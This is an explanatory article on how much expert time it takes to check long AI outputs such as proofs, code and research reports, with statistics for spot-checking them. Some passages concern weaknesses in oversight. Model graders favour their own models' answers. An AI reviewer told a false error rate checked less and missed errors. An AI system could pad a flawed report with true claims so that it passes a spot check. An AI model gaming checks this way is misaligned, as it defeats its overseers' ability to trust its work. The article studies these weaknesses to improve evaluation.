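# The cost of checking long AI outputs: proofs, codebases and research reports

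## Why checking a long output can take as long as producing it

Checking an AI output means deciding whether it is good enough to use. For a short answer this takes seconds. AI systems now also write mathematical proofs, changes to large programs and long research reports, and AI has sped up producing this work more than checking it. The person who must accept or reject it may need hours of expert time to decide. That person may be a journal referee, the maintainer of a software project, a client who ordered a report, or a researcher who grades AI systems.

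In 2025 the AI company OpenAI hired experts to do this kind of judging on a large scale. Its benchmark GDPval, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, consists of jobs from 44 occupations that take a professional about seven hours on average. A grader, such as an industrial engineer, receives the client's request, the reference files, and two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work, some by a human professional and some by AI systems. She ranks them and justifies the ranking in writing. She has no answer key, because a task like designing a factory layout has no single right answer. Each comparison took over an hour on average, according to Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) in *GDPval*.

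That hour is the *checking cost* of her verdict, meaning the expert time or money needed to decide whether an output is acceptable. The *checking ratio* is the checking time divided by the time a skilled person needs to produce the same output. At a ratio of 0.1, an expert can check ten outputs in the time it takes to produce one. At a ratio of 1, she could have produced the output herself in the time she spent checking it.

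A checker can accept bad work, and then whoever relies on it suffers the consequences, often much later. She can also reject good work, and then someone spends hours redoing it unnecessarily. GDPval gives some idea of how often careful experts are too quick to reject. OpenAI took tasks on which its model GPT-5 had lost to the human professional and asked other experts to rate the work again. About 23% of the new ratings put the model's work ahead of the human's, and roughly 29% called it bad or catastrophic. The most common rating was that the model's work was usable but weaker.

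### Why people expect checking to be cheap

Many well-known puzzles are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking a filled grid only requires looking for repeated digits in its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a series of trial divisions, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. In both cases the rules for a right answer are complete in advance, and the checker needs only the puzzle and the answer.

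Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, classes the sudoku as easy to check, along with formal proofs (proofs written so that a small program can check every step) and code that has to pass one specific test. His hard class contains similar tasks, such as checking a proof in ordinary prose, checking an academic paper, and deciding whether code fulfils its specification (the full statement of what it must do). The same program can therefore be easy or hard to check, depending on what the evaluator wants to know. Running one test may take a second, but passing it doesn't show that the program does everything else its users need.

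### What the checker has to do

Length alone is a poor guide to how long an output takes to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in research, treats checking time as depending on how new the contribution is, what evidence is available, what the checker knows and what would happen if someone relied on a mistake. Half a page of argument in an unfamiliar field can take a week to check, while a hundred pages of addresses are easy to compare with a register.

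*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) divides the checking of scientific work into several tasks. The checker identifies the central claims, finds the evidence for each, and recovers the assumptions, including unstated ones. The checker also tests whether the evidence supports the claims, judges whether the methods suit the question, and keeps track of the limitations and contradictions that qualify the result. Some of this can be done quickly by skimming, and reviewers can often form a first opinion of a paper's novelty or importance from the abstract and their knowledge of the field. Most of the effort goes into checking what Ma calls validity, whether the claims follow from the evidence, methods and assumptions, because that requires tracing long chains of reasoning.

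Ma attributes much of the work of checking to prose. An author has in mind something like a network of claims that rest on evidence and on other claims. A paper presents that network in one reading order and leaves out many of the links. To rebuild it, the checker has to match slightly different wordings of a claim in the abstract and the conclusion, find the evidence in an appendix, and work out an assumption that the author found too tedious to state. Every new reader has to repeat this work. If an AI system wrote the text, there may never have been a network behind it. Ma gives no timings to support this argument, and prose can hardly be the whole explanation, because a checker who had the complete network would still have to judge whether the method was the right one.

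Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief, one page of figures from three companies' filings that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other only reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Including corrections, the first analyst's checking ratio is a little under 0.38 (34/90). This is an easy case because each figure can be settled by a source and none depends on another.

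Suppose the brief also argues that one of the companies will run out of cash. The checker has to work out which figures the argument rests on and whether its assumption about interest rates is reasonable. If one figure is wrong, she has to trace the error through everything that depends on it. The brief may also leave out a pending lawsuit. She would notice that only by going through the filings with the company's cash in mind, which is a large part of the work of writing the brief.

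Some checks require redoing the work. *Managing Verification Debt* lists reproducing a result and conducting an experiment among the things a checker may have to do. Reproducing a result takes a checker about as long as it would take a skilled producer, or longer if she starts without the background, even when the result turns out to be sound.

### What OpenAI measured

GDPval allows a rough estimate of the checking ratio for professional work. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, production took 404 minutes on average, and the grading software recorded an average of 109 minutes for an expert's first grading. The ratio is 109/404, or 0.27.

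Both numbers in that ratio are uncertain. The task writers reported their own production times, which other experts reviewed, and Patwardhan and colleagues also give a mean of 9.49 hours for the same set, which would lower the ratio to 0.19. The graders ranked at least two pieces of work, so they had more to read than someone checking a single output, but they could also compare versions of the same work, which most evaluators cannot do.

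The 109 minutes of grading also produced a fairly unreliable verdict. OpenAI scored agreement between two graders as 1 if they picked the same winner, one half if one picked a winner and the other a tie, and 0 if they picked opposite winners. Pairs of experts averaged 70.8%, compared with the 50% expected if both picked winners at random. If every comparison had one right answer and experts erred independently, 71% agreement would mean that each expert was right about 82% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, because the graders also weighed style and format, so some of the disagreement is surely taste.

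The usual remedy is to have more people check the output. OpenAI had three experts grade each output for its main results. At 109 minutes each, three first readings take 327 minutes, or 81% of the time a professional needs to do the task from scratch.

GPT-5 finished its deliverables in roughly four and a half minutes, about 90 times faster than the experts. Checking a deliverable once took an expert about 24 times as long as GPT-5 took to produce it. OpenAI also calculated the time needed if an expert reviews the model's single attempt and does the whole task herself whenever that attempt falls short. This routine would be only 1.12 times faster than the expert doing the task unaided.

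Models did best on tasks of under two hours, and their results declined steadily as tasks grew longer. Someone checking longer work therefore has more to read and more reason to expect errors in it.

### Outputs are getting longer

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the standard measure of how long a task they can handle. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model has an even chance of completing. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, reached about two hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, about twelve, according to the unsigned summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Twelve hours is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. When METR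 added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. The seven months in that title describe the trend from 2019 to 2025, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human times are hard to get for long tasks. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.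 Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

On tasks as long as an AI agent's 50% time horizon, about half the attempts fail, and the failures are concentrated in certain tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. An evaluator with a single output cannot tell from the task's length which group the task belongs to.

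METR also built its suite from tasks that a program can score, so the trend comes from work that is easy to check. METR found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the same kind of output as a whole. In November 2026, METR moved towards harder-to-score work with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that in one of the new tasks models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from the same month, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes far shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. If that is right, evaluators need to check more, because a model can write a long report on a task well beyond its horizon, and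 the report will look just as finished as one on a task it can do.

### Three choices for the evaluator

An evaluator can check all of a long output, have a machine check it, or check part of it.

Checking every output in full limits how much AI can save. Lijo calculated that on GDPval, even if GPT-5 never made a mistake, an expert who spent 109 minutes reviewing each output could work at most 3.6 times as fast as an expert without AI. OpenAI estimated that the average review cost $86 and the average task $361. An $86 review may be reasonable for a legal filing, but it is expensive when repeated for a thousand routine reports.

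A machine check costs much less. For prose and spreadsheets, the checker is usually a *model grader*, an AI model that judges outputs. OpenAI's grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not assess them reliably. The grader ran on GPT-5 and agreed with the experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with models' tendency to favour their own answers.

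Newer systems check in more detail. *VeriHarness* (2026) uses a model to check each claim in a long deliverable against evidence. The method adds waiting time and uses ten attempts at each task. It doesn't give each attempt an overall score, so an evaluator who needs to grade one report would have to work out the grade from the individual findings.

An AI reviewer can also check too little. In a small experiment with one model, Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-drafted briefs and told it that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than it did when given the true error rate. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

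Checking only part of an output saves time roughly in proportion to how much the evaluator skips, but any errors in the skipped part remain. The analyst who spent six minutes on the brief learned almost nothing about the figures he never compared with the filings. If he had picked three of the nine figures at random and checked those properly, he would have had some basis for estimating how many of the other six were wrong. Sampling a forty-page argument is harder than sampling a column of figures, because the evaluator must first decide what counts as one piece and what counts as an error in it.

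## Dividing the output into units and defining an error

Before checking anything, the evaluator saves a final version of the output, lists the units she could check, and writes down what will count as an error. A *unit* is a part of the output that a checker judges at one time, such as a figure, a claim, a lemma (an intermediate result in a proof) or a file of code. For the brief with nine figures from company filings, she takes a few minutes to save the draft, number the figures, and decide that a figure is wrong if it differs from the filing by more than rounding.

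The reviewer saves the draft because an AI system can rewrite a document in seconds. If it changes one assumption after she has started, a sentence she has already approved may become false even though its wording is the same. Her list of units has to be complete because she will later pick from it at random, and a claim that isn't on the list can't be picked. She defines errors in advance because it is tempting to excuse a borderline figure in a draft that otherwise looks good.

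### What counts as an error

Checkers can disagree about even simple facts. *FActScore* (2023), which scores a text by the share of its small factual claims that a source supports, gives the example of the claim that the actor Chadwick Boseman was a producer. He produced one music video but isn't known as a producer, so a checker could mark the claim either way.

A checker who compares a summary only with its source document will mark every outside fact as an error. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), this rule penalizes human writers more than AI systems, because people more often add outside facts to give context, while models more often make them up.

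The definition must also cover units that inherit an error. If the brief gives the wrong cash balance and then calculates how many months the cash will last, the number of months is wrong even though the division is right. The annotators for *FActScore* put claims that build on an unsupported claim in a separate class. An evaluator can do the same or count both errors, as long as she decides beforehand.

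A plain count of errors gives a misspelled name the same weight as a wrong cash balance, so she also needs severity classes. A workable set is *fatal* (the output is unusable for its purpose), *major* (someone must correct the error before relying on that part) and *minor* (the error would mislead nobody). The class depends on what the client will do with the output. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, weights claims by risk, so a wrong dose would count more than a wrong date.

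The success rate can depend heavily on which classes of error are counted. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 problems from a public list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. Human mathematicians graded 200 of its answers and left 12 more ungraded as ambiguous. They judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 solved the problem Erdős had in mind. The success rate among graded answers is 31.5% if only invalid mathematics counts as an error, and 6.5% if answering the wrong question also counts.

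### How large a unit should be

Small units are quick to judge and make errors easy to locate, but the checker may need information from the surrounding text.

| Unit | What the checker decides | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence or claim | Whether a source supports it | Conditions that appear elsewhere in the text |
| Lemma | Whether the argument proves the statement | Later steps that use the lemma outside its conditions |
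| Function | Whether it gives the right result for its inputs | Unexpected inputs from other functions |
| File | Whether its functions work together | Conflicts with the rest of the program |
| Experiment | Whether the method and data support the result | Conclusions that go beyond the result |

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) shows why the choice of unit matters with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." A checker who sees only that France has 64.5 million people may mark it wrong because her source includes the overseas departments. If the whole sentence is one unit, a wrong year makes all of it wrong, even though the population figure is right. *TriQua* keeps the date and the exclusion attached to the population figure but scores each of the three parts, so a sentence with only the year wrong gets two points out of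 three.

One test compared two ways of scoring 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, by small facts and by whole claims. With the main model, the scores based on small facts differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.090 for the scores based on whole claims. The gain is small, and the human scores also came from counting small facts, which favours the first method.

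### How splitting changes the score

A text's accuracy score can depend on the method used to split it into claims. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) split biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models in seven ways and scored every version with FActScore. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, depending on the method. Six methods used a language model to do the splitting, and their average scores ranged from 33.0% to 35.3%. The seventh used a grammar parser and scored 24.1%. The parser sometimes produced claims that the text never made, such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. Wanner and colleagues recommend dropping any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. Doing so raised the parser's score to 27.6%, still well below the others.

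The methods that produced the fewest and the most claims both scored 33.0% on the same biographies, which works out to about 14 unsupported claims per biography for the first method and about 29 for the second. An error count therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how she divided the text.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested whether splitting a text into claims helps a checker reach the right verdict on the whole text. The checker was GPT-4o-mini with web search, and the texts were ChatGPT's answers to general-knowledge questions. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on supported and unsupported answers so that guessing gives 50%, was 65.3% on undivided answers. It was 67.3% when one method split each answer into about five claims, and 57.9% when another method split each into nearly nine.

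Those two methods differed in more than the number of claims, so Hu and colleagues also had a model split passages into an exact number of pieces. They scored the checker with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against wrongly flagged ones. On single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. On nine-sentence passages, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

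They explain the pattern with a simple model, in which splitting helps when

A(k_d) × (1 − E) > A(k_o) × (1 − e_r).

Here A is the checker's accuracy, which falls as the text gets more complex, k_o is the complexity of the original text, and k_d is that of the pieces. e_r is the chance that one search for evidence fails, and E is the accumulated error from splitting the text and searching once per piece. Suppose splitting raises A from 0.70 to 0.90 and each search fails 5% of the time, independently. Splitting stops helping once E passes about 26%, and six searches are enough to reach that, even if the splitting itself adds no error.

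Splitting is rarely perfect. Hu and colleagues found that it drops context, leaves vague references, breaks simple facts into needless fragments, and alters meanings. Having a model find and fix these faults in its own list raised the balanced accuracy of the nine-claim method from 57.9% to 67.0%. This is a good reason to compare the list of units with the original text before judging any of them.

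Other evidence suggests that the damage is often modest. In *VetScore*, a hand check of 120 random segments found problems with the splitting in 11, most of them minor. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* used four scoring methods with claims of different sizes. All four rated human summaries above those by models, though no model came first on all four. Large differences in quality seem less likely than small ones to disappear when the unit changes.

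All of these experiments used automatic checkers, which typically see one claim and some evidence. A person with the whole text open can look up a missing date, but that takes up some of the time that small units should save her. A reasonable choice is the smallest unit that she can judge and that still includes its conditions. If she is comparing several outputs, she should split all of them by the same rule.

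### When one error ruins the whole

A survey report is an *additive output*, meaning its value falls gradually as wrong units accumulate. Two false claims among 2,000 do little damage, because a reader can still use the other 1,998. A proof is a *weakest-link output*, because one wrong step can leave the theorem unproved.

Suppose each of a proof's 2,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that every step is right is 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%. For a 95% chance of an error-free proof, the chance of error at each step could be no more than about 1 in 39,000.

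The independence assumption matters a great deal. If errors come in blocks of ten consecutive steps, and each block is wrong with probability 0.1%, the share of wrong steps is still 0.1%. But there are only 200 chances for an error, and the proof is error-free about 82% of the time.

The error rate here also depends on the size of the unit. If we group the same proof's 2,000 independent steps into 100 lemmas of 20 steps each, about 2% of the lemmas contain an error.

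Fact-checking methods differ in how they combine verdicts on individual facts. In its test of splitting claims into facts, *MiniCheck* (2024) accepts a claim only if the source supports every fact in it, while FActScore reports the percentage of facts that are supported. An answer with ten facts, one of them false, fails under the first rule and scores 90% under the second. Under the first rule, one wrong verdict from the checker is also enough to reject a sound output.

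In most long outputs, some errors do limited harm that adds up, while others can each ruin the whole output. In a software change, for example, a misleading comment does limited harm, but an error in the function that checks passwords can expose every user.

### Drawing a dependency graph

A dependency graph shows which units depend on which others. The evaluator draws a point for each unit, works out which units it depends on, and draws an arrow from each of those to the unit. She then counts how many units depend on each one, directly or indirectly.

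The brief's argument that one of the three companies will run out of cash has seven units.

| Unit | Relies on | Units that rest on it |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | | 3 |
| Interest-rate assumption | | 3 |
| Cash balance | | 2 |
| Monthly spending | | 2 |
| Interest cost | Debt, interest-rate assumption | 2 |
| Months of cash left | Cash balance, monthly spending, interest cost | 1 |
| Conclusion | Months of cash left | 0 |

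She marks the debt and the interest-rate assumption and checks them first, because an error in either would force her to redo three later units. Counting dependent units isn't enough, because only one unit relies on the months of cash left, but if that figure is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too. She therefore also works backwards from the conclusion and marks everything it relies on, which here means all six other units. The conclusion doesn't rely on the figures for the other two companies, so an error in one of them wouldn't affect it.

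Mathematicians who write formal proofs already use such graphs. Many write in Lean, a language for these proofs, and plan the work in a document called a blueprint. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes how the person writing a blueprint lists what each result uses, and software draws the graph. A theorem can have two lists, one for the definitions needed to understand its statement and one for the lemmas in its proof. A wrong definition changes what the theorem means, while a wrong lemma may only require a different proof. This distinction is also useful for prose.

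A long output can have a fairly simple dependency graph. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) arranges 111 lemmas and theorems in seven layers, from facts about a single step at the bottom to a result at the top. Of the 56 results the project set out to prove, ten needed no helper lemma, and the others each relied directly on one to four earlier results.

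Hidden dependencies are harder to draw in a graph. *DAPS* (2026), which collected the graphs of 53 blueprint projects, separates dependencies that are explicit in a Lean statement from those that come only through details Lean fills in automatically. A checker reading ordinary prose has to find both kinds herself.

A graph can also make work look more finished than it is. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), about a formal proof of a result in quantum computing theory, warns that a point marked complete may link to a weaker statement than the intended one. The project uses scripts to flag suspicious points, and people then decide whether the statement is right.

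### Faults that belong to no unit

An output can be wrong even if every unit is right. One section of a report may put a market at $2 billion and another at $3 billion, each with a respectable source. A checker who judges the claims one by one will pass both.

The order of true statements can also mislead. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They had a model split each summary into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write them up as a new story. In their example, a man's violence comes before the couple's breakup and the woman's outing with someone else. The reordered version suggests that the outing provoked the violence.

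They then tested whether automatic checkers could tell the true summaries from the shuffled ones, scored on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. FActScore, which checks each fact separately, scored 50.45. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 64.23 when it judged the whole text at once. A newer model would probably score higher on the whole text, but a method that checks facts separately ignores their order, no matter how good its model is.

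Checking each item on the list will not catch omissions, such as a pending lawsuit that the brief might not mention. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of AI systems that discuss news articles with one another, found that even when many facts survive, losing caveats or counterevidence can make them misleading. *Beyond Precision* (2026) scores completeness separately by comparing an answer with a list of facts it should contain, giving more weight to the important ones. An evaluator can write her own shorter list from the client's request before reading the output, so that it does not influence what she includes.

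Finally, an output can correctly answer the wrong question. In 50 of the 63 technically correct answers that Feng and colleagues found, the system had solved a problem that Erdős didn't intend. Most often it had misread a technical term with more than one accepted meaning. Sometimes the website had copied the problem wrongly, and in one case Erdős's own wording was flawed. Similarly, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), an AI system first settled one version of that problem, and it took another attempt to settle the version that mathematicians on the website's forum agreed was the real one.

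These faults need a separate pass over the whole output. The evaluator first lists what the request asks for and what a good answer must cover. She then reads the output from beginning to end, looking for missing points, conflicting statements, terms that change meaning, and conclusions that go further than the evidence. She describes each fault in words, because an omission has no passage to highlight, and leaves these faults out of the error rate for the units.

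If she finds a fatal fault at this stage, she can reject the output without checking any units. But she can't shorten the pass by sampling, because two pages far apart may contradict each other. The pass can also take longer than checking the units. For Feng and colleagues, the longest and hardest step was finding out whether the answers addressed the intended problems and whether someone had already published a solution.

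## Sampling units: how many checks support which guarantee

Suppose a research report contains 2,000 claims and has passed a read-through for omissions and contradictions. At five minutes a claim, checking them all would take 167 hours. An evaluator with five hours can check 60. Checking only some of the units is called a *spot check*. If she picks the 60 at random, with every claim equally likely to be chosen, the spot check is also a *random sample*, and she can use it to draw conclusions about the 1,940 claims she didn't check.

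She can't do this if she picks the claims herself. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, lets its examiners choose loans by judgment when they are looking for problems. In an example from the OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), examiners take 24 loans out of 100, including the four that look riskiest, and find that the bank has misclassified five, including all four risky ones. The examiners may report the five errors, but the OCC forbids them to use such a sample to estimate how many of the 100 loans the bank misclassified, because they picked loans where they expected problems.

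### When every checked claim is right

Suppose a share p of the claims is wrong. A claim picked at random is right with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The 95% *upper bound* is the error rate at which a clean sample would turn up only one time in 20:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

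For 60 clean checks, p, the upper limit on the error rate, is 4.87%, or about 97 wrong claims in the report. The report may have no errors, but if it had more than about 97, the evaluator would have had less than a 5% chance of drawing 60 claims without finding an error.

The *rule of three* is a shortcut for the same calculation. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. Sixty clean checks give a bound of about 5%, and 300 give about 1%. The exact number for a 1% bound is 299, which would take her 25 hours. Halving the bound roughly doubles the work. Raising the confidence level adds less work. The OCC's examiners need 59 clean checks for a 5% bound at 95% confidence and 90 at 99%.

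Financial auditors work with nearly the same numbers. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US board that oversees auditors of public companies, an auditor who finds no lapses in 60 items may conclude that the risk of the true lapse rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low. If she finds two or more, she may have to conclude that the risk is too high.

These formulas treat the picks as independent, as if the evaluator could draw the same claim twice. In practice she sets each claim aside once she has checked it. If K of the N claims are wrong, the exact chance of a clean sample is

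C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric probability. For the 2,000-claim report, it lowers the bound after 60 clean checks from 97 wrong claims to 95, and 277 clean checks are enough to rule out an error rate of 1%. The correction matters more for short outputs. In the brief with nine figures from company filings, three clean random checks still leave room for four wrong figures among the other six. The simple formula would leave room for five.

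For long outputs, length barely affects the upper bound on the error rate. If 60 checked claims are all correct, the bound is about 4.9% whether the report has 2,000 claims or two million. However, the number of wrong claims the bound allows grows from 95 in the shorter report to about 97,000 in the longer one.

### When some checked claims are wrong

If the evaluator finds errors, the upper bound is the error rate at which she would have only a 5% chance of finding that few or fewer. With k wrong claims among n, she solves

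Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

for p. This is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, bound, and any statistics package will calculate it. One wrong claim among 60 is a sample error rate of 1.7%, but the upper bound is 7.7%, or about 153 wrong claims in the report. Two wrong claims raise it to 10.1%, or about 202.

The OCC publishes these bounds for its standard sample sizes. Here they are with the number of wrong claims each would allow in the 2,000-claim report.

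| Wrong claims found | Upper bound after 59 checks | Upper bound after 299 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00% (100 claims) | 1.00% (20 claims) |
| 1 | 7.79% (156 claims) | 1.58% (32 claims) |
| 2 | 10.29% (206 claims) | 2.09% (42 claims) |
| 3 | 12.62% (252 claims) | 2.57% (51 claims) |
| 5 | 17.00% (340 claims) | 3.48% (70 claims) |

Software often prints a two-sided interval instead, with a 2.5% risk at each end. For one error in 60, it runs from 0.04% to 8.9%. Its upper end is higher than 7.7% because it is a 97.5% bound, so she should state whether her interval is one-sided or two-sided.

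She should also calculate a separate bound for each severity class, as the OCC's examiners do for violations of different laws. If sixty checks turn up two minor errors and no fatal ones, the bounds are 10.1% for minor errors and 4.9% for fatal ones. Some of the claims she draws will be impossible to check, perhaps because the source is behind a paywall or no longer exists. She shouldn't replace them with easier ones, because claims with missing sources are probably wrong more often than the rest. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should ordinarily count an item they can't test as a failure.

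All these bounds assume the checker recognises every wrong claim she looks at. Checkers miss some, so the true bounds are higher.

### Looking for a single fatal error

An error rate of up to 4.9% may be tolerable in a survey report, but not in a weakest-link output such as a 2,000-step proof. If exactly one step is wrong, a random sample of n steps contains it with probability n/2,000. Checking 60 steps finds it 3% of the time, and checking 299 finds it 15% of the time. To be 95% sure of finding it, the checker has to read 1,900 of the 2,000 steps.

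With two wrong steps, it takes 1,553 checks to have the same 95% chance of finding at least one, and with ten, it takes 517. The fewer errors a proof has, the less likely a partial check is to find one, unless the author has encoded the proof so that any error shows up almost everywhere.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated how far a clean spot check should change the evaluator's mind. Let g be her estimate, before checking, of the chance that the output is sound, and q the chance that a flawed output passes. After a pass, the chance that it is sound is

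g / (g + (1 − g) × q).

Suppose she gives the proof a 50% chance of being sound and thinks a flawed proof would have one wrong step. Then q after 60 checks is 0.97, and a pass raises her estimate to 50.8%. A pass after 1,900 checks would raise it to about 95%.

Bańka and Chudziak also tested the effect of length. They built sets of claims from a fact-checking dataset, put two false or unsupported claims in each flawed set, and checked five claims at random from each set. Flawed sets of 10 claims passed 22% of the time, and flawed sets of 80 passed 88% of the time. For a pass to mean an 80% chance that the set was sound, the checker had to examine 5 claims out of 10, but 40 out of 80. They used the dataset's labels as the verdicts, so real checkers would do worse.

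An AI system can therefore make a flawed report more likely to pass by padding it with true claims. Bańka and Chudziak recommend limiting output length or increasing the number of checks as outputs get longer. This is compatible with the OCC's practice of using the same sample size for any large population, because its examiners estimate the share of items that are wrong, and the precision of that estimate depends on how many items they check. The chance of catching a particular error depends instead on the fraction they check.

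### Claims that are wrong together

Errors in a report tend to cluster. If the AI system misreads a source, several claims that cite it may be wrong. Suppose the report cites 200 sources and takes ten claims from each.

Sixty claims drawn at random from all 2,000 give a valid bound however the errors cluster, because the calculation only needs every set of 60 claims to be equally likely. But the evaluator would have to consult about 52 different sources. She could work faster by drawing six sources at random and checking all ten claims from each. She would still make 60 checks, but checking a second claim from the same source would partly repeat what she learned from the first.

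Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of claims she checks per source and ρ is the correlation between claims from the same source. If ρ is 0, claims from one source are no more alike than any others. If it is 1, they are all right or all wrong together. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging m independent results divides the variance by m, but correlated results also contribute m(m − 1) covariances, each ρ times the variance of a single result. Dividing the total by m² leaves the usual variance multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

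With ten claims per source and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the design effect is 3.7, so her 60 checks provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. If she finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 17%, or about 340 wrong claims, compared with 97 for a random sample of 60 claims. With a correlation of 1, her checks provide only as much information as six independent ones, and the bound rises to 39%.

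Checking several claims per source can still be worthwhile if sources take long to read. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to find and read a source and two minutes to check each claim against it. Checking one claim per source then takes 22 minutes per independent check. If errors in claims from the same source have a correlation of 0.3, checking ten claims per source takes about 15 minutes for evidence equal to one independent check, and checking five takes about 13. The best number depends on the correlation, which the checker can't estimate from a sample with no errors. She has to take the figure from earlier reports or make a cautious guess. The most cautious choice is to count each source as one check.

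Evaluators of AI systems face the same difficulty when they generate test cases from templates. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing generative AI, warns that cases from one template can be dependent, so the sample looks larger than it is and the intervals may be too narrow. The claims in a single report also form a cluster. Sixty claims checked without finding an error support a bound for the report they came from, but give little evidence about the same system's next report on another topic.

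### Checking the risky parts more often

An evaluator usually knows something about where errors are likely or would be serious. Auditors following the PCAOB's standard use such knowledge to examine every item that could by itself cause a serious misstatement. They may sort the rest into groups of similar items, or *strata*, and sample from each. Similarly, an evaluator could check every claim that a report's main conclusion relies on and sample the others.

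She can also sample some strata more heavily, as long as she corrects for it afterwards. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 claims contain calculations and the other 1,800 are routine. She draws 30 from each group and finds three errors among the calculations and none among the routine claims. The raw error rate of 3/60, or 5%, is misleading because she oversampled the calculations. Each calculation she checked represents 200/30, or about 6.7, calculations, and each routine claim represents 60. The reweighted estimate is therefore 3 × 200/30 = 20 wrong claims, or 1% of the total.

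If those 20 errors are all in the calculations, she had a 97% chance of finding at least one. With 60 claims drawn from the whole report, the chance would have been only 46%. But risk-weighting weakens the overall guarantee. To be 95% sure about both groups at once, she can calculate a 97.5% bound for each and add them. With no errors in 30 routine checks, up to 208 routine claims could be wrong, and with three errors in 30 calculation checks, up to 53 calculations could be wrong. The total is 261, or 13% of the report. The uneven sample is better for finding errors to correct, but spreading her checks evenly would give the tightest bound on the whole report.

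*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an expert check of 100 claims from the 14,274 that an automatic checker had accepted. The claims were about European heart-treatment guidelines, and the experts did not know how they had been chosen. Of 89 claims from a random stratum, two were wrong (2.2%). The other 11 were claims that a separate judging step had disputed, and three of those were wrong (27.3%). Reweighting the two groups gives an error rate of 3.2%, which would mean about 452 wrong claims, with a 95% interval from 95 to 963. These rates imply that disputed claims made up only about 4% of the total. Two of the five errors were the same wrong heart-rate threshold in two different answers, so errors were somewhat clustered even in this small sample.

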